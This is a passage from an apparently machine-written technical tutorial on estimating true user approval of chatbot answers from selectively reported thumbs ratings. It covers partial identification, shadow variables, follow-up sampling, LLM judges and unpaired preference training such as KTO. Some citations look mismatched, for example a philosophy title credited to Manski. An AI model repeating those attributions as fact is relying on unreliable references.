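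The same reasoning can apply to a comparison of topics. Suppose users rate 2% of the writing answers they like and 5% of those they dislike, and that both rates are three percentage points higher for code. If users actually approve of 80% of writing answers and 45% of code answers, the odds of disapproval are 4.9 times as high for code, but only 3.1 times as high in the ratings. The log can't establish this pattern of reporting, but a team confident of it from other evidence could conclude, without knowing the exact rates, that the true gap between code and writing is at least as large as the gap in the ratings.

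### What the unrated answers add

So far the calculations have used only rated answers. A full log also contains the number of answers shown, which gives u and d separately:

u = q · s₊

d = (1 − q) · s₋

These are two equations with three unknowns, q, s₊ and s₋. Many combinations of approval and reporting habits would produce exactly the same log.

| q | s₊ | s₋ | κ | Thumbs-up per 1,000 | Thumbs-down per 1,000 |
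|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 3.3% | 0.17 | 20 | 30 |
| 40% | 5% | 5% | 1 | 20 | 30 |
| 62.5% | 3.2% | 8% | 2.5 | 20 | 30 |
| 80% | 2.5% | 15% | 6 | 20 | 30 |
| 90% | 2.2% | 30% | 13.5 | 20 | 30 |

The log does rule out some values. A reporting rate can't exceed 1, so q must be at least u and 1 − q must be at least d:

u ≤ q ≤ 1 − d

In the running example, approval lies between 2% and 97%. If it is 2%, every user who approved gave a thumbs-up, and everyone who stayed silent was displeased. If it is 97%, every displeased user gave a thumbs-down. Every value in between also fits the data, because s₊ = u/q and s₋ = d/(1 − q) are then valid reporting rates.

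This is a standard result for missing data. The economist Manski (2026) derives it in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* by splitting the population into cases with and without an observed outcome. The data contain no outcomes for the second group, so its average could be anything from 0 to 1. The range of possible values for the overall average is therefore as wide as the share of outcomes that are missing, which is 95% here. Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value.

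Such a wide range may seem useless. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but Cochran later decided the resulting figures were too large to be helpful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly criticizes worst-case ranges for treatment effects, which often include zero. Comparisons of thumbs ratings have the same problem. In the earlier table of 10,000 answers, approval could be anywhere from 2.6% to 98.4% for writing and from 1.4% to 95.6% for code, so the counts alone don't show which topic has the better answers.

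Manski defends these ranges because they separate what the data show from what the analyst has assumed. The usual alternative is to assume that outcomes are missing at random, which he considers rarely credible when researchers only observe a population. For thumbs ratings, this means assuming that silent users approve at the same 40% rate as users who rated, when the silent users' true rate is about 64%. An analyst who labels the share of thumbs-up "user satisfaction" on a dashboard makes this assumption implicitly.

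Between these extremes, an analyst can use partial knowledge of κ. Dividing the equation for u by the equation for d and solving for q gives

q = u · κ / (u · κ + d)

In the running example, the formula gives an approval of 40% at κ = 1, 62.5% at κ = 2.5 and 80% at κ = 6. Approval under the formula always rises with κ, so a range for κ gives a range for approval. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each added assumption narrows the result.

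| Assumption | Range for approval |
|---|---|
| None | 2% to 97% |
| Displeased users are at least as likely to rate (κ ≥ 1) | 40% to 97% |
| κ is between 1 and 6 | 40% to 80% |
| κ is exactly 2.5 | 62.5% |

Stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. The assumption in the second row of the table is probably reasonable for a chatbot, but it would have been wrong for the LaunchCast radio listeners. The assumption in the last row requires a precise number that can't be determined from the log. Frauen and colleagues suggest this kind of analysis for preference data, along with explicit models of why labels are missing.

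Knowing why some ratings are missing can also narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for a survey of HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing for reasons that the study treats as unrelated to infection, such as careless record-keeping. Similarly, if a software fault hid the thumbs buttons on a random 400 of the 1,000 answers, the other 600 would represent all 1,000, and the range would be 3.3% to 95%. The range barely narrows because most of the ratings are missing for another reason: users saw the buttons and ignored them.

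### When the log contains only approval

If a product records only thumbs-up, or only copying, there is no equation for d. The remaining equation is u = q · s₊, so the data determine q · s₊ but not q or s₊ separately. A 2% thumbs-up share could mean that users approve of 62.5% of answers and give a thumbs-up to 3.2% of those, or that they approve of 20% and give a thumbs-up to 10% of those. The approval rate could be anything from 2% to 100%. Bekker and Davis make the same point about PU learning in general, where either a low class prior or a low labeling rate can explain why a case has no label.

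Under the SCAR assumption, s₊ is the same for every approved answer, so the chance of a thumbs-up is proportional to the chance of approval, and ranking answers by either gives the same order. The log still doesn't determine the class prior, because doubling s₊ and halving every approval probability gives the same data, provided that s₊ stays below 1.

The gaps between answers also differ from those in the previous sections. If one answer has 90% approval and another has 60%, their chances of a thumbs-up differ by a factor of 1.5, while their odds of approval differ by a factor of 6. Using the logarithm of the thumbs-up probability as the training reward would therefore favour the better answer much less than using the true log-odds.

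PU researchers recover the class prior by adding an assumption about the answers themselves. Bekker and Davis list four such assumptions, from strongest to weakest, all of which also assume SCAR.

- **Separable classes.** Approved and disapproved answers don't overlap. Any given kind of answer pleases either everyone or no one, so the thumbs-up mark out the kinds of answer that please.
- **An anchor set.** Some recognisable group of answers, defined by particular features, pleases everyone. The share of thumbs-up in that group equals s₊.
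- **A positive function.** The group that pleases everyone exists, but picking it out can take any function of the features.
- **Irreducibility.** The mix of disapproved answers doesn't contain the whole mix of approved answers as one of its ingredients.

Suppose a log of 10,000 answers has 200 thumbs-up, and its anchor set is 500 unit conversions that pleased every user, 16 of which got a thumbs-up. Then s₊ is 16/500 = 3.2%, and overall approval is 2%/3.2% = 62.5%. If only 90% of users liked the conversions, about 2.9% of the conversions would get a thumbs-up, and the estimate would rise to 69%. If every user liked them but felt less need to praise such routine answers, and s₊ were only 2.4% for them, the estimate would be 83%.

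Irreducibility is a weaker assumption, but it can fail for ordinary data. In the earlier example, now with topic as the only feature in the log, users approve of 80% of the 500 writing answers and 45% of the 500 coding answers. Of the 625 approved answers, 400 (64%) are writing and 225 (36%) are code. Under SCAR, the thumbs-up have the same proportions. An estimator that relies on irreducibility finds the largest set of answers in the whole log that could have this 64:36 mix. That set contains all 500 writing answers and 281 coding answers, so the estimated approval rate is 78%, while the true rate is 62.5%. The estimator has in effect treated writing as an anchor set, although users disliked a fifth of the writing answers.

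More detailed features would help if they revealed a kind of answer that pleases everyone, but there may be no such kind, because users differ in their tastes and needs. In that case the method gives only an upper limit on approval, even with unlimited data and SCAR satisfied. The error carries over into training because most PU formulas take the class prior as an input. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an explicit penalty for a wrong prior in its upper limit on a classifier's error.

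A method that estimates approval and reporting together can have the same problem. In ImplicitRM, the reward model that Wang and colleagues train on actions such as copying, one network estimates the chance that a user likes an answer and another estimates the chance that a user acts. Both networks take the same text as input, and the model assumes that liking and acting are independent given that text. Training alternates between estimating the probability that each uncopied answer belongs to each of the hidden groups and updating the two networks to fit those estimates.

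The likelihood of the data depends only on the product of the two networks' outputs. An answer with a 2% chance of being copied could have a 62.5% chance of approval and a 3.2% chance of action, or a 3.2% chance of approval and a 62.5% chance of action. Once the product matches the data, the updates leave both outputs unchanged, apart from the effect of a small smoothing constant in the formulas. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities are already correct, but data on copying alone can't establish that they are. If the method does separate the two outputs, it must be because of something else, such as the networks' starting values or the limits their design places on how each output can vary with the text.

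### A variable that changes rating but not approval

Researchers can learn more by varying how easy it is to rate an answer, for example by showing random groups of users different buttons, as described earlier. Economists call the button design an instrument if it changes the chance of a rating and is unrelated to approval. Random assignment helps with the second condition but doesn't guarantee it, because a request for a rating that interrupts people may annoy them enough to change what they think of the answer.

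Each design gives a range for approval, and if true approval is the same for all of them, it must lie where the ranges overlap. Suppose one design encourages praise and collects 300 thumbs-up and 40 thumbs-down per 1,000 answers, while another encourages complaints and collects 60 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down. The first gives a range of 30% to 96% and the second 6% to 80%. Together they give 30% to 80%, which is narrower than either. The narrowest range may not affect the overlap. In an example of Manski's, data from three clinicians put patients' survival at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. The overlap is 50–60%, with both ends set by the two wider ranges.

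Comparing the two designs can also show that ratings are not missing at random. If opinion had no effect on who rates, the share of thumbs-up among ratings would be the same for both designs, apart from sampling noise. In this example, the share is 88% for one and 23% for the other.

An instrument doesn't usually determine a single value of q. Two designs give four equations, a thumbs-up share and a thumbs-down share for each, but there are five unknowns: q and two reporting rates per design. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2016) reach the same conclusion in *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable*, but count six unknowns and five equations because they include the size of the groups. They show that the problem becomes solvable if a logistic model describes the chance of a response and the instrument shifts the log-odds of responding equally for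 both outcomes. They apply this to HIV testing in Botswana, where some people refused the test. The instruments were interviewer characteristics, such as age and experience, which could affect whether someone agreed to a test but not whether they were infected.

For thumbs buttons, this solution is fragile. Suppose a new design doubles the odds that a user rates, whether pleased or displeased. In the running example, s₊ rises from 3.2% to 6.2% and s₋ from 8% to 14.8%, so thumbs-up grow by a factor of 1.94 and thumbs-down by 1.85. The small difference between these factors is the only information the experiment adds about q. If the design had doubled the rates instead of the odds, both factors would be exactly 2 for any value of q. At low rating rates, the two patterns are almost impossible to tell apart. Even with 100,000 answers per design, the gap between 1.94 and 1.85 is only slightly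 larger than its standard error.

### A variable related to approval but not to rating

The opposite kind of variable, called a shadow variable, is more powerful. The team observes it for every answer, and it is related to approval but has no further connection with rating once approval is known. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, illustrate it with a study of children's mental health in Connecticut. Some teachers didn't return their assessments, possibly because of what they thought of the child. A parent's report was available for every child, and it was probably related to the teacher's opinion but unlikely to affect whether the teacher replied, given that opinion.

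Survey statisticians sometimes call this a "nonresponse instrumental variable", as in *Semiparametric response model with nonignorable nonresponse* (2018). The name makes it easy to confuse with the instrument described above, although the two require nearly opposite assumptions.

For thumbs ratings, a shadow variable might be whether the code in an answer passes an automatic test. Let q₁ be approval when it passes and q₀ approval when it fails, with u₁, d₁, u₀ and d₀ for the corresponding thumbs shares. By assumption, s₊ and s₋ are the same in both groups. Since q₁ = u₁/s₊ and 1 − q₁ = d₁/s₋, and these two must add up to 1,

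u₁ / s₊ + d₁ / s₋ = 1

u₀ / s₊ + d₀ / s₋ = 1

The two equations now have a single solution for the two unknowns as long as approval differs between the groups. Suppose 5,000 answers passed and got 128 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, while 5,000 failed and got 72 and 220. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down shares are 2.56% and 1.6% for answers that passed, and 1.44% and 4.4% for those that failed. Solving gives s₊ = 3.2% and s₋ = 8%, so approval is 80% for answers that passed, 45% for those that failed and 62.5% overall. Miao and colleagues describe the general result for yes-or-no outcomes, which other researchers proved in 2003.

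The earlier table of writing and coding answers had the same counts, which could reflect either a real difference in quality or fussier programmers. Using topic as the shadow variable would attribute the difference to quality, but only by assuming that programmers and writers have the same reporting rates, which is the point in dispute. A test result is a better candidate because users may never see it.

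The assumption that displeased users are equally likely to rate answers that pass and fail the test could still be wrong. Disapproval ranges from mild disappointment to fury, and an answer whose code doesn't run may provoke stronger feelings than one whose code runs but is badly organised. Suppose displeased users rate 12% of the answers that failed the test and 8% of those that passed. The equations then give 69% approval overall instead of 62.5%. Nobody could detect this error from the log, because there are two equations with two unknowns and no third equation to check the solution against. A test with three possible grades would provide one, and a clear conflict between the three equations would show that something was wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the assumption holds, since some violations would fit all three.

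*Semiparametric Optimal Estimation With Nonignorable Nonresponse Data* (2016) notes more generally that the existence of such a variable is hard to verify from the observed data. The method's usefulness also depends on how closely the variable tracks approval. If approval were 64% for answers that passed and 61% for those that failed, the two equations would be almost identical, and small sampling errors would produce large errors in the solution.

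A pass-or-fail result is enough for identification only because approval is also binary. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2015), in *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random*, note that a binary shadow variable is not enough when the outcome is continuous, such as a satisfaction score on a sliding scale.

### Assuming the shape of the distribution

Heckman's selection model, which economists have used since the 1970s, would give each user a hidden level of satisfaction and a hidden urge to rate. The user approves if satisfaction is above zero and rates if the urge is above zero. The model relies on the assumption that both vary around their averages according to a bell curve. A correlation between them makes the ratings unrepresentative, and it is negative if dissatisfied users feel a stronger urge to rate.

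This model has three unknowns (average satisfaction, the average urge to rate and the correlation), but the log still supplies only two equations, so it cannot determine all three without further information. In the running example, the model fits the log perfectly with a correlation of 0, which implies 40% approval, with −0.3, which implies about 65%, or with −0.5, which implies about 79%.

Adding an instrument supplies the missing equations, and the bell curves then serve the purpose that the logistic model served for Sun and colleagues. They point out that Heckman's model generally needs normally distributed errors to give a unique answer, and that its estimates can be sensitive to this assumption. *Semiparametric Optimal Estimation With Nonignorable Nonresponse Data* notes that researchers can't directly check whether an outcome is normally distributed when some of its values are missing.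 Even a complete set of formulas may not give a unique answer. Miao and colleagues observe that a normally distributed outcome combined with a logistic model of response can fit the same data in more than one way.

The bell-curve assumption is especially hard to support for thumbs ratings, because nobody observes satisfaction as a number. The log records only whether it was above or below zero, and only for the 5% of users who rated. Asking a random sample of the users who didn't rate would provide direct evidence about them without this assumption, as long as most of those asked reply.

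## Getting the missing information: random requests, follow-up and outside knowledge

A full log of answers gives the thumbs-up share u and the thumbs-down share d. A team that could also measure approval, q, could work out both reporting rates. The most direct way to measure q is to ask users about randomly chosen answers.

### Asking for ratings on random answers

Suppose an assistant has shown 100,000 answers and its users have the rating habits of the running example, so the log holds 2,000 thumbs-up and 3,000 thumbs-down. The team also requests ratings on randomly chosen answers and collects 400 of them, 250 positive. If everyone who was asked replied, estimated approval is 250/400, or 62.5%, with a standard error of

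√(0.625 × 0.375 / 400) = 0.024

The 95% margin of error is about twice that, or 5 points either way. Using u and d, the reporting rates are s₊ = 0.02/0.625 = 3.2% and s₋ = 0.03/0.375 = 8%, so κ is 2.5. With the margin of error, κ ranges from about 2 to 3.1. The 5,000 volunteered ratings have a much smaller margin of error, 1.4 points, but their estimate of 40% is wrong.

The team should calculate u and d from answers shown without a rating request, because a request on the screen can change whether people use the ordinary buttons. It should also record each answer's chance of being selected for a request. If the app asks each user at most once a week, an answer to someone who gets 100 answers a week has a 1% chance of selection, while an answer to someone who gets five has a 20% chance. The team must then weight each requested rating by one divided by that chance, or the result will mostly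 describe light users.

Measuring small differences between model versions takes many ratings. With 400 ratings for each of two versions, the margin of error on the difference in approval is nearly 7 points. A team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point improvement needs about 4,000 completed ratings per version. Measuring approval by topic also takes many ratings, because each topic needs its own 400 for a 5-point margin.

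Measuring κ once and reusing it saves money. If the shares next month are 2.2% thumbs-up and 2.4% thumbs-down, a κ of 2.5 implies that approval has risen to 70%. But if κ has fallen to 2, approval is only 65%, and most of the apparent gain comes from a change in who complains. A new button design or a new model is a good reason to measure κ again.

### People who ignore the request

Even when the team chooses at random which answers to ask about, users still choose whether to reply, and most people ignore pop-ups. Suppose the team sends 1,000 random requests, and 200 of the 625 users who approve reply, along with 200 of the 375 who disapprove. The team again has 400 completed ratings, but now 50% of them are approvals, even though 62.5% of the users it asked approve.

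Hansen and Hurwitz proposed a remedy for mail surveys in 1946: draw a random sample of the people who did not reply and pursue them by a more expensive method. Here the team might pick 120 of the 600 silent users and offer a small payment for a single tap. If all 120 reply and 85 approve, the estimate weights the two groups by their sizes:

0.4 × (200/400) + 0.6 × (85/120) = 62.5%

The margin of error is about 5.3 points. Roughly 85% of the variance comes from the 120 follow-up replies, because each represents five people.

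Smith (2009), in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, tried this on nurses in California and Pennsylvania. The first mailing went to about 165,000 nurses and had response rates of 27% and 39%. Smith then followed up 1,300 of those who hadn't replied and got answers from 91%, thanks to payments and, above all, a shorter questionnaire. The new respondents differed demographically from the first group, but gave their hospitals the same average ratings. In California, for example, 10.6% of the new respondents were men, compared with 6% in the first round.

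For those hospital ratings, the follow-up made the estimate worse. There was no bias to remove, and the combined estimate had more than four times the error of the first sample alone. Other questions did have bias. In Pennsylvania, for example, nurses who hadn't responded at first reported more burnout. Smith could not have known which questions were biased without doing the follow-up. A chatbot team has the same problem, and can't solve it by checking that people who reply resemble those who don't in topic, device or country.

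The method assumes that everyone in the follow-up sample responds, which *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* (Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) calls unrealistic today. If 91% of the 120 users replied, the team would still lack answers for 9% of the silent group, or 5.4% of all answers, and its estimate of approval could be anywhere in a range 5.4 points wide even before sampling error. If only half replied, the range would be 30 points wide. The usual fix is to treat those who reply as representative of those who don't, which brings back the missing-at-random assumption for a smaller group.

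It is therefore better to pursue a few people persistently than to ask many people once. In simulations with business survey data, Neusy and colleagues compared ways to spend a fixed follow-up budget. Following up the smallest sample that used the whole budget gave the highest expected response rate and came close to minimising both bias and total error. They also relay a warning that the first round should close before the follow-up sample is drawn, because late replies are hard to handle without further assumptions. For thumbs ratings, that means waiting until few users are still likely to respond to the original request.

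### Whether a requested rating means the same thing

A user who presses thumbs-down unprompted has a complaint, but one who answers a request may have skimmed the text and formed no opinion, and may press thumbs-up just to dismiss the request. If politeness raised measured approval from 62.5% to 70%, the calculated κ would be 3.5 instead of 2.5. An annoying request could instead lower measured approval and the calculated κ.

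Listeners' volunteered and requested song ratings in the LaunchCast experiment mostly agreed, which is reassuring. But those listeners heard a clip of each song first, whereas someone asked about yesterday's chatbot answer has to remember it or reread it.

A team can test for the problem by requesting ratings from a random sample of users who have already volunteered one and checking whether the two ratings match. It can also vary the wording of the request and add a "no opinion" button to learn how many silent users have nothing to report. Even an accurate requested rating may differ from the volunteered one, because a user who rereads an answer may notice a mistake they missed the first time. The team therefore has to decide whether it wants to measure first impressions or considered judgments.

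### Experts and model judges as substitutes

Experts can judge whether an answer is correct, which users often can't, but they are less good at judging whether a particular user liked it. The three annotators of recipe and DIY conversations mentioned earlier agreed with each other far more than with the users. Language models cost less than experts but have the same difficulty.

In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared model judges' ratings with 90 Chinese users' own ratings of 6,474 answers about travel, recipes, gifts and learning plans. General-purpose judges' ratings correlated with the users' at only 0.13 to 0.21. Giving the judge a summary of how the same user had rated other conversations raised the correlation to 0.36, and a stronger model with such summaries reached 0.42 on a subset of 20 users. In *Language Models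 Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 users of a personalised research tool. Model judges predicted these users' satisfaction no better than always guessing the most common verdict.

Some studies report much higher agreement, but with a different group of people. In *GAUGE* (2026), two model judges' scores had correlations of about 0.83 and 0.85 with the satisfaction scores of outside annotators, who had only read the conversations. The annotators agreed with each other no more closely than that. Their satisfaction scores predicted task completion no better than chance, so a judge can match human readers' scores very well and still miss failures.

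Agreement between judges is weak evidence too. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, two model judges had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other and 0.13 with human annotators, and both were more lenient than the humans.

Asking a model narrower questions helps it predict human judgements. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) found that when a model was asked directly about overall satisfaction, its answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with human judgements, even after calibration. Its calibrated answers to eight narrower questions explained about three quarters of the variance. But the calibration adapts to individual human judges, so it needs ratings from them, which users who never rate don't provide.

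### Combining random ratings with model scores

A weak judge can still make a random sample go further. Prediction-powered inference takes the average user rating in the sample and adjusts it if the sample happens to contain answers that the judge finds unusually good or bad. A formula in Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, can be written as

estimate = Ȳ + λ · (F̄_rest − F̄_sample)

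Ȳ is the users' average rating in the random sample, F̄_sample is the judge's average score on the same answers, and F̄_rest is its average score on all the other answers. λ sets how much weight the judge's scores get. The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, however biased the judge is, because a constant bias cancels in the subtraction.

Consider a judge that accepts 90% of the answers users like and 50% of those they dislike. It accepts 75% of all answers, which is more than users like. Suppose users like 64% of the 400 sampled answers and the judge accepts 78% of them. The sample is, by chance, slightly better than the rest, so with λ = ½ we subtract half of the 3-point gap between the judge's acceptance rates on the sample and on all answers. The estimate falls to 64% − 1.5 points = 62.5%.

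With λ = 1, the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a margin of 4.7 points for this judge, the same as the 400 ratings would give without it. A weaker judge at this full weight would make the estimate less precise than using no judge. The best value, λ = ½, reduces the margin to 4.2 points, which would take 500 ratings without the judge.

Gao and colleagues show that, when comparing two systems, the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences. The same algebra applies to estimating a single approval rate, so a correlation of 0.2 saves 4% of the ratings, 0.42 saves 18% and 0.85 saves 72%. On the evidence above, a general-purpose judge of user satisfaction saves almost none, while a judge with access to each user's rating history might save a sixth.

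A simpler way to use the same scores is to sort all answers into ten groups by judge score, request ratings from each group in proportion to its size, and average the group results, weighted by group size. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested this on existing sets of human judgements. On the preference data, mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher without the groups. With the groups, even the best possible linear prediction-powered correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

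They also tried collecting more labels from groups where the judge was unsure. This helped some evaluations but raised the error by 72% for one question-answering system. The judge was nearly certain about its top group, so the rule cut that group from 25 labels to five, although humans rejected 23% of the answers in it. Every requested label was available in these tests. With real users, reply rates will differ between groups, and those who don't reply will still need follow-up.

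None of this works if the labels are ratings that users chose to give. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) derives the standard estimator for outcomes that are missing completely at random. Extensions covered in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) allow the chance of a label to depend on recorded features, but not on the opinion itself, and they require every kind of case to have some chance of a label. In the running example, the judge would accept 33 of the 50 answers that users chose to rate. The formula with λ = ½ then gives 40% + 4.5 points = 44.5%, far below the true 62.5%.

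A different correction can recover the right answer from those same 50 ratings. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adjusts a judge's overall verdict for its error rates. If the judge accepts a share t of the answers users like, a share f of those they dislike and a share p overall, then

q = (p − f) / (t − f)

The judge accepts 90% of the thumbs-up responses and 50% of the thumbs-down responses, so q is (0.75 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 62.5%. This works because the judge's verdict acts as a shadow variable, like the code test in the previous section.

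It also has the same weakness, because a judge that detects the same glaring faults as users may reject the answers that displeased users are most eager to rate. With only 50 ratings, t and f would be very uncertain anyway. A random sample provides t and f without this selection problem, but it also provides q.

### Correcting for topic

A team that can't interrupt its users may try to correct the volunteered ratings using what it already knows. The standard first step is post-stratification, the reweighting used in the earlier example of writing and code. It averages the topics' thumbs-up shares, weighting each topic by how common it is in all traffic. This doesn't remove any bias that arises because displeased users rate more often within a topic.

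Morandi and Viswanathan took 20,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 10, and counted a score of 7 or more as approval. This gave a true approval rate of 62.5%. They then grouped the prompts into 18 topics and dropped 49% of the answers because their prompts fitted no topic well. In a real product, the estimate would leave out traffic from such prompts.

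They then hid the scores and simulated users. In each topic, users who approved of an answer had a chance of rating it drawn uniformly between 2% and 12%, and users who disapproved were up to 10 times as likely to rate. All ratings were honest. About 17% of answers got a rating, several times the share in real products.

Five of the methods they compared were Bayesian models, which start from a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data. This prior is different from the class prior. One of the models applied post-stratification. Three others estimated separate reporting rates for pleased and displeased users. Of these three, one kept the rates the same in every topic, and the other two let them vary, one with vague priors and the other with informative priors. The fifth model ignored topics.

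| Method | Estimated approval | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 62.5% | |
| Plain average of ratings | 26.2% | |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 37.9% | |
| Post-stratification by topic | 36.4% | 33.1% to 39.5% |
| One pair of reporting rates for all topics | 84.7% | 83.2% to 86.0% |
| No topics | 37.1% | 18.7% to 58.6% |
| Rates vary by topic, weak priors | 30.0% | 14.0% to 52.7% |
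| Rates vary by topic, informed priors | 54.8% | 37.6% to 72.0% |

Inverse-probability weighting weights each rating by one divided by its chance of appearing. Here that chance was the topic's overall rating rate, so the method is another form of post-stratification and gives a similar result. The model with one pair of reporting rates assumes that topic is a shadow variable, which is false in this simulation. Its estimate is 22 points too high, with an interval less than 3 points wide.

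Only the informed model's interval contained the true value. Its priors put the reporting rate of pleased users around 7% and κ around 2.5, but did not constrain approval. Morandi and Viswanathan then repeated the exercise with different limits on κ. The table shows the error in percentage points.

| Highest κ in any topic | Plain average | Post-stratification | Weak priors | Informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
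| 1 (opinion doesn't affect rating) | 2.5 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

When users' opinions had no effect on whether they rated, the informed model was off by 12.5 points, five times the error of the plain average. Its prior is that displeased users rate more often, and the ratings alone can't correct it. The error could be even larger for a product like LaunchCast, where people may be more inclined to praise than to complain.

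In a further test with κ up to 10, they redrew the simulated reporting rates 50 times. The informed model's 95% interval contained the true value in all 50 runs, and the post-stratification interval in none. The median interval width was 40 points for the informed model and 6 for post-stratification. Both models used the same ratings, so most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about reporting rates, which more volunteered ratings would not remove. About 1,700 volunteered ratings and a good prior gave a 40-point interval, while 400 randomly requested ratings would give a 10-point interval if everyone responded.

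### How good was the prior?

The 50-out-of-50 result depends on how well the prior matched the simulator, and the match was close. Pleased users' rates in the simulator averaged 7%, the same as the prior's central value. The simulator's κ had a median of about 3.2, against 2.5 in the prior. The standard deviations on a logarithmic scale were also similar, at 0.48 and 0.66 in the simulator and 0.5 and 0.6 in the priors. The test shows that the model works when the operator's beliefs about reporting are nearly right, but only the runs with other limits on κ show how it performs when they are wrong.

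Morandi and Viswanathan stress that the priors describe how users respond and contain no information about quality. But u = q · s₊, so once the team sees u, any belief about s₊ implies a belief about q. In the main simulation, thumbs-up made up about 4.4% of answers. Dividing by 7%, the prior's central value for s₊, gives an estimate of 62% for q, almost exactly the true value. With a central value of 10%, which the paper uses in its worked example for another product, the estimate would be 44%.

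They also argue that an operator can read the priors off a dashboard without any labels. A dashboard shows u and d, whose ratio is

d/u = κ · (1 − q)/q

The ratio depends on both κ and approval, so many combinations of the two fit the same counts. The paper proposes calculating κ from the ratio by assuming that approval is about 50%, which makes κ equal to d/u and s₊ equal to 2u. Putting these values back into the equations always returns the assumed 50% approval. A much better assistant, with 90% approval and the same reporting rates, would have a d/u of 0.28. Using the 50% assumption, we would conclude that pleased users are more than three times as likely to rate as displeased ones, and again that half of users approve.

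The paper argues that this isn't circular, because the priors are wide enough to absorb the error. For approval between 30% and 70% and a d/u of 2, it calculates that κ could be from 0.9 to 4.7. Both ends of that range fall outside the prior's one-standard-deviation band, which the paper gives as 1.4 to 4.6, though it says the range fits comfortably within the band. The survey figures it cites as independent support, 1.5 to 6 pieces of negative feedback for each positive one, are also ratios of counts, so they mix κ with approval in the same way.

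Predicting the ratings well doesn't show that a model's prior is right. The informed and post-stratification models predicted the held-out rating counts about equally well, but their estimates of approval were 18 points apart. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend varying the priors to see whether the estimate changes, and comparing it with a small set of answers that people have judged for quality. A few hundred random requests for ratings, followed up when users ignore them, would supply that set and also measure κ.

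## Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down together

Several methods can train a model on all 50 ratings in the running example, even if no two ratings concern the same prompt. How much selective reporting distorts the result depends on the method and on whether the reporting ratio κ is constant, varies only with the prompt, or varies with the answer.

### A reward model that predicts ratings

The simplest method keeps the two steps of RLHF and trains the reward model to predict whether each rating is a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. If the model gives a response the score r, its predicted probability of a thumbs-up is σ(r). The loss, binary cross-entropy, is −log σ(r) after a thumbs-up and −log(1 − σ(r)) after a thumbs-down, so it is small when the model gave the actual rating a high probability.

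The slope of the loss with respect to the score r is σ(r) − F, where F is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Suppose all 50 ratings, 20 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down, were for one kind of answer, which starts with a score of 0. Each thumbs-up contributes a slope of −0.5 and each thumbs-down a slope of 0.5, so the average is (30 − 20) × 0.5/50 = 0.1. Training moves the score against the slope, so a step of size 1 takes it from 0 to −0.1. Further steps take it to −0.41, where the predicted chance of a thumbs-up is 40% and the average slope is zero.

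This loss assumes that the ratings an answer receives are representative of users' opinions of it. If those opinions affect whether users rate the answer, the score is off by log κ. In theory, this error distorts the final policy only when κ varies between answers, as explained earlier.

### Rewards without a reward model

Most newer methods train the policy directly. They build on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for pairs of answers. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy given earlier produces

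β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − β · log Z(x)

The left side is the implied reward, which is positive when the policy makes an answer more likely than the reference model does. DPO applies the Bradley–Terry model to the implied rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer:

DPO loss = −log σ(implied reward of preferred − implied reward of rejected)

Both answers have the same prompt and therefore the same Z(x), so Z(x) cancels when their rewards are subtracted. A single rating provides no second reward to subtract, so methods for unpaired ratings need another baseline for the implied reward.

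### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) borrows its baseline from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In this theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and usually feel losses more strongly. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, apply the idea to the log-ratio r = log(π/π_ref), leaving β for a later step. The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which equals the average r of the policy's own answers. The value of a rated answer is

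after a thumbs-up: v = λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀))

after a thumbs-down: v = λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r))

Training maximises the average value. The value of a thumbs-up answer rises as the answer becomes more likely, the value of a thumbs-down answer falls, and both curves flatten at the ends. The weights for desirable and undesirable answers, λ_D and λ_U, both default to 1.

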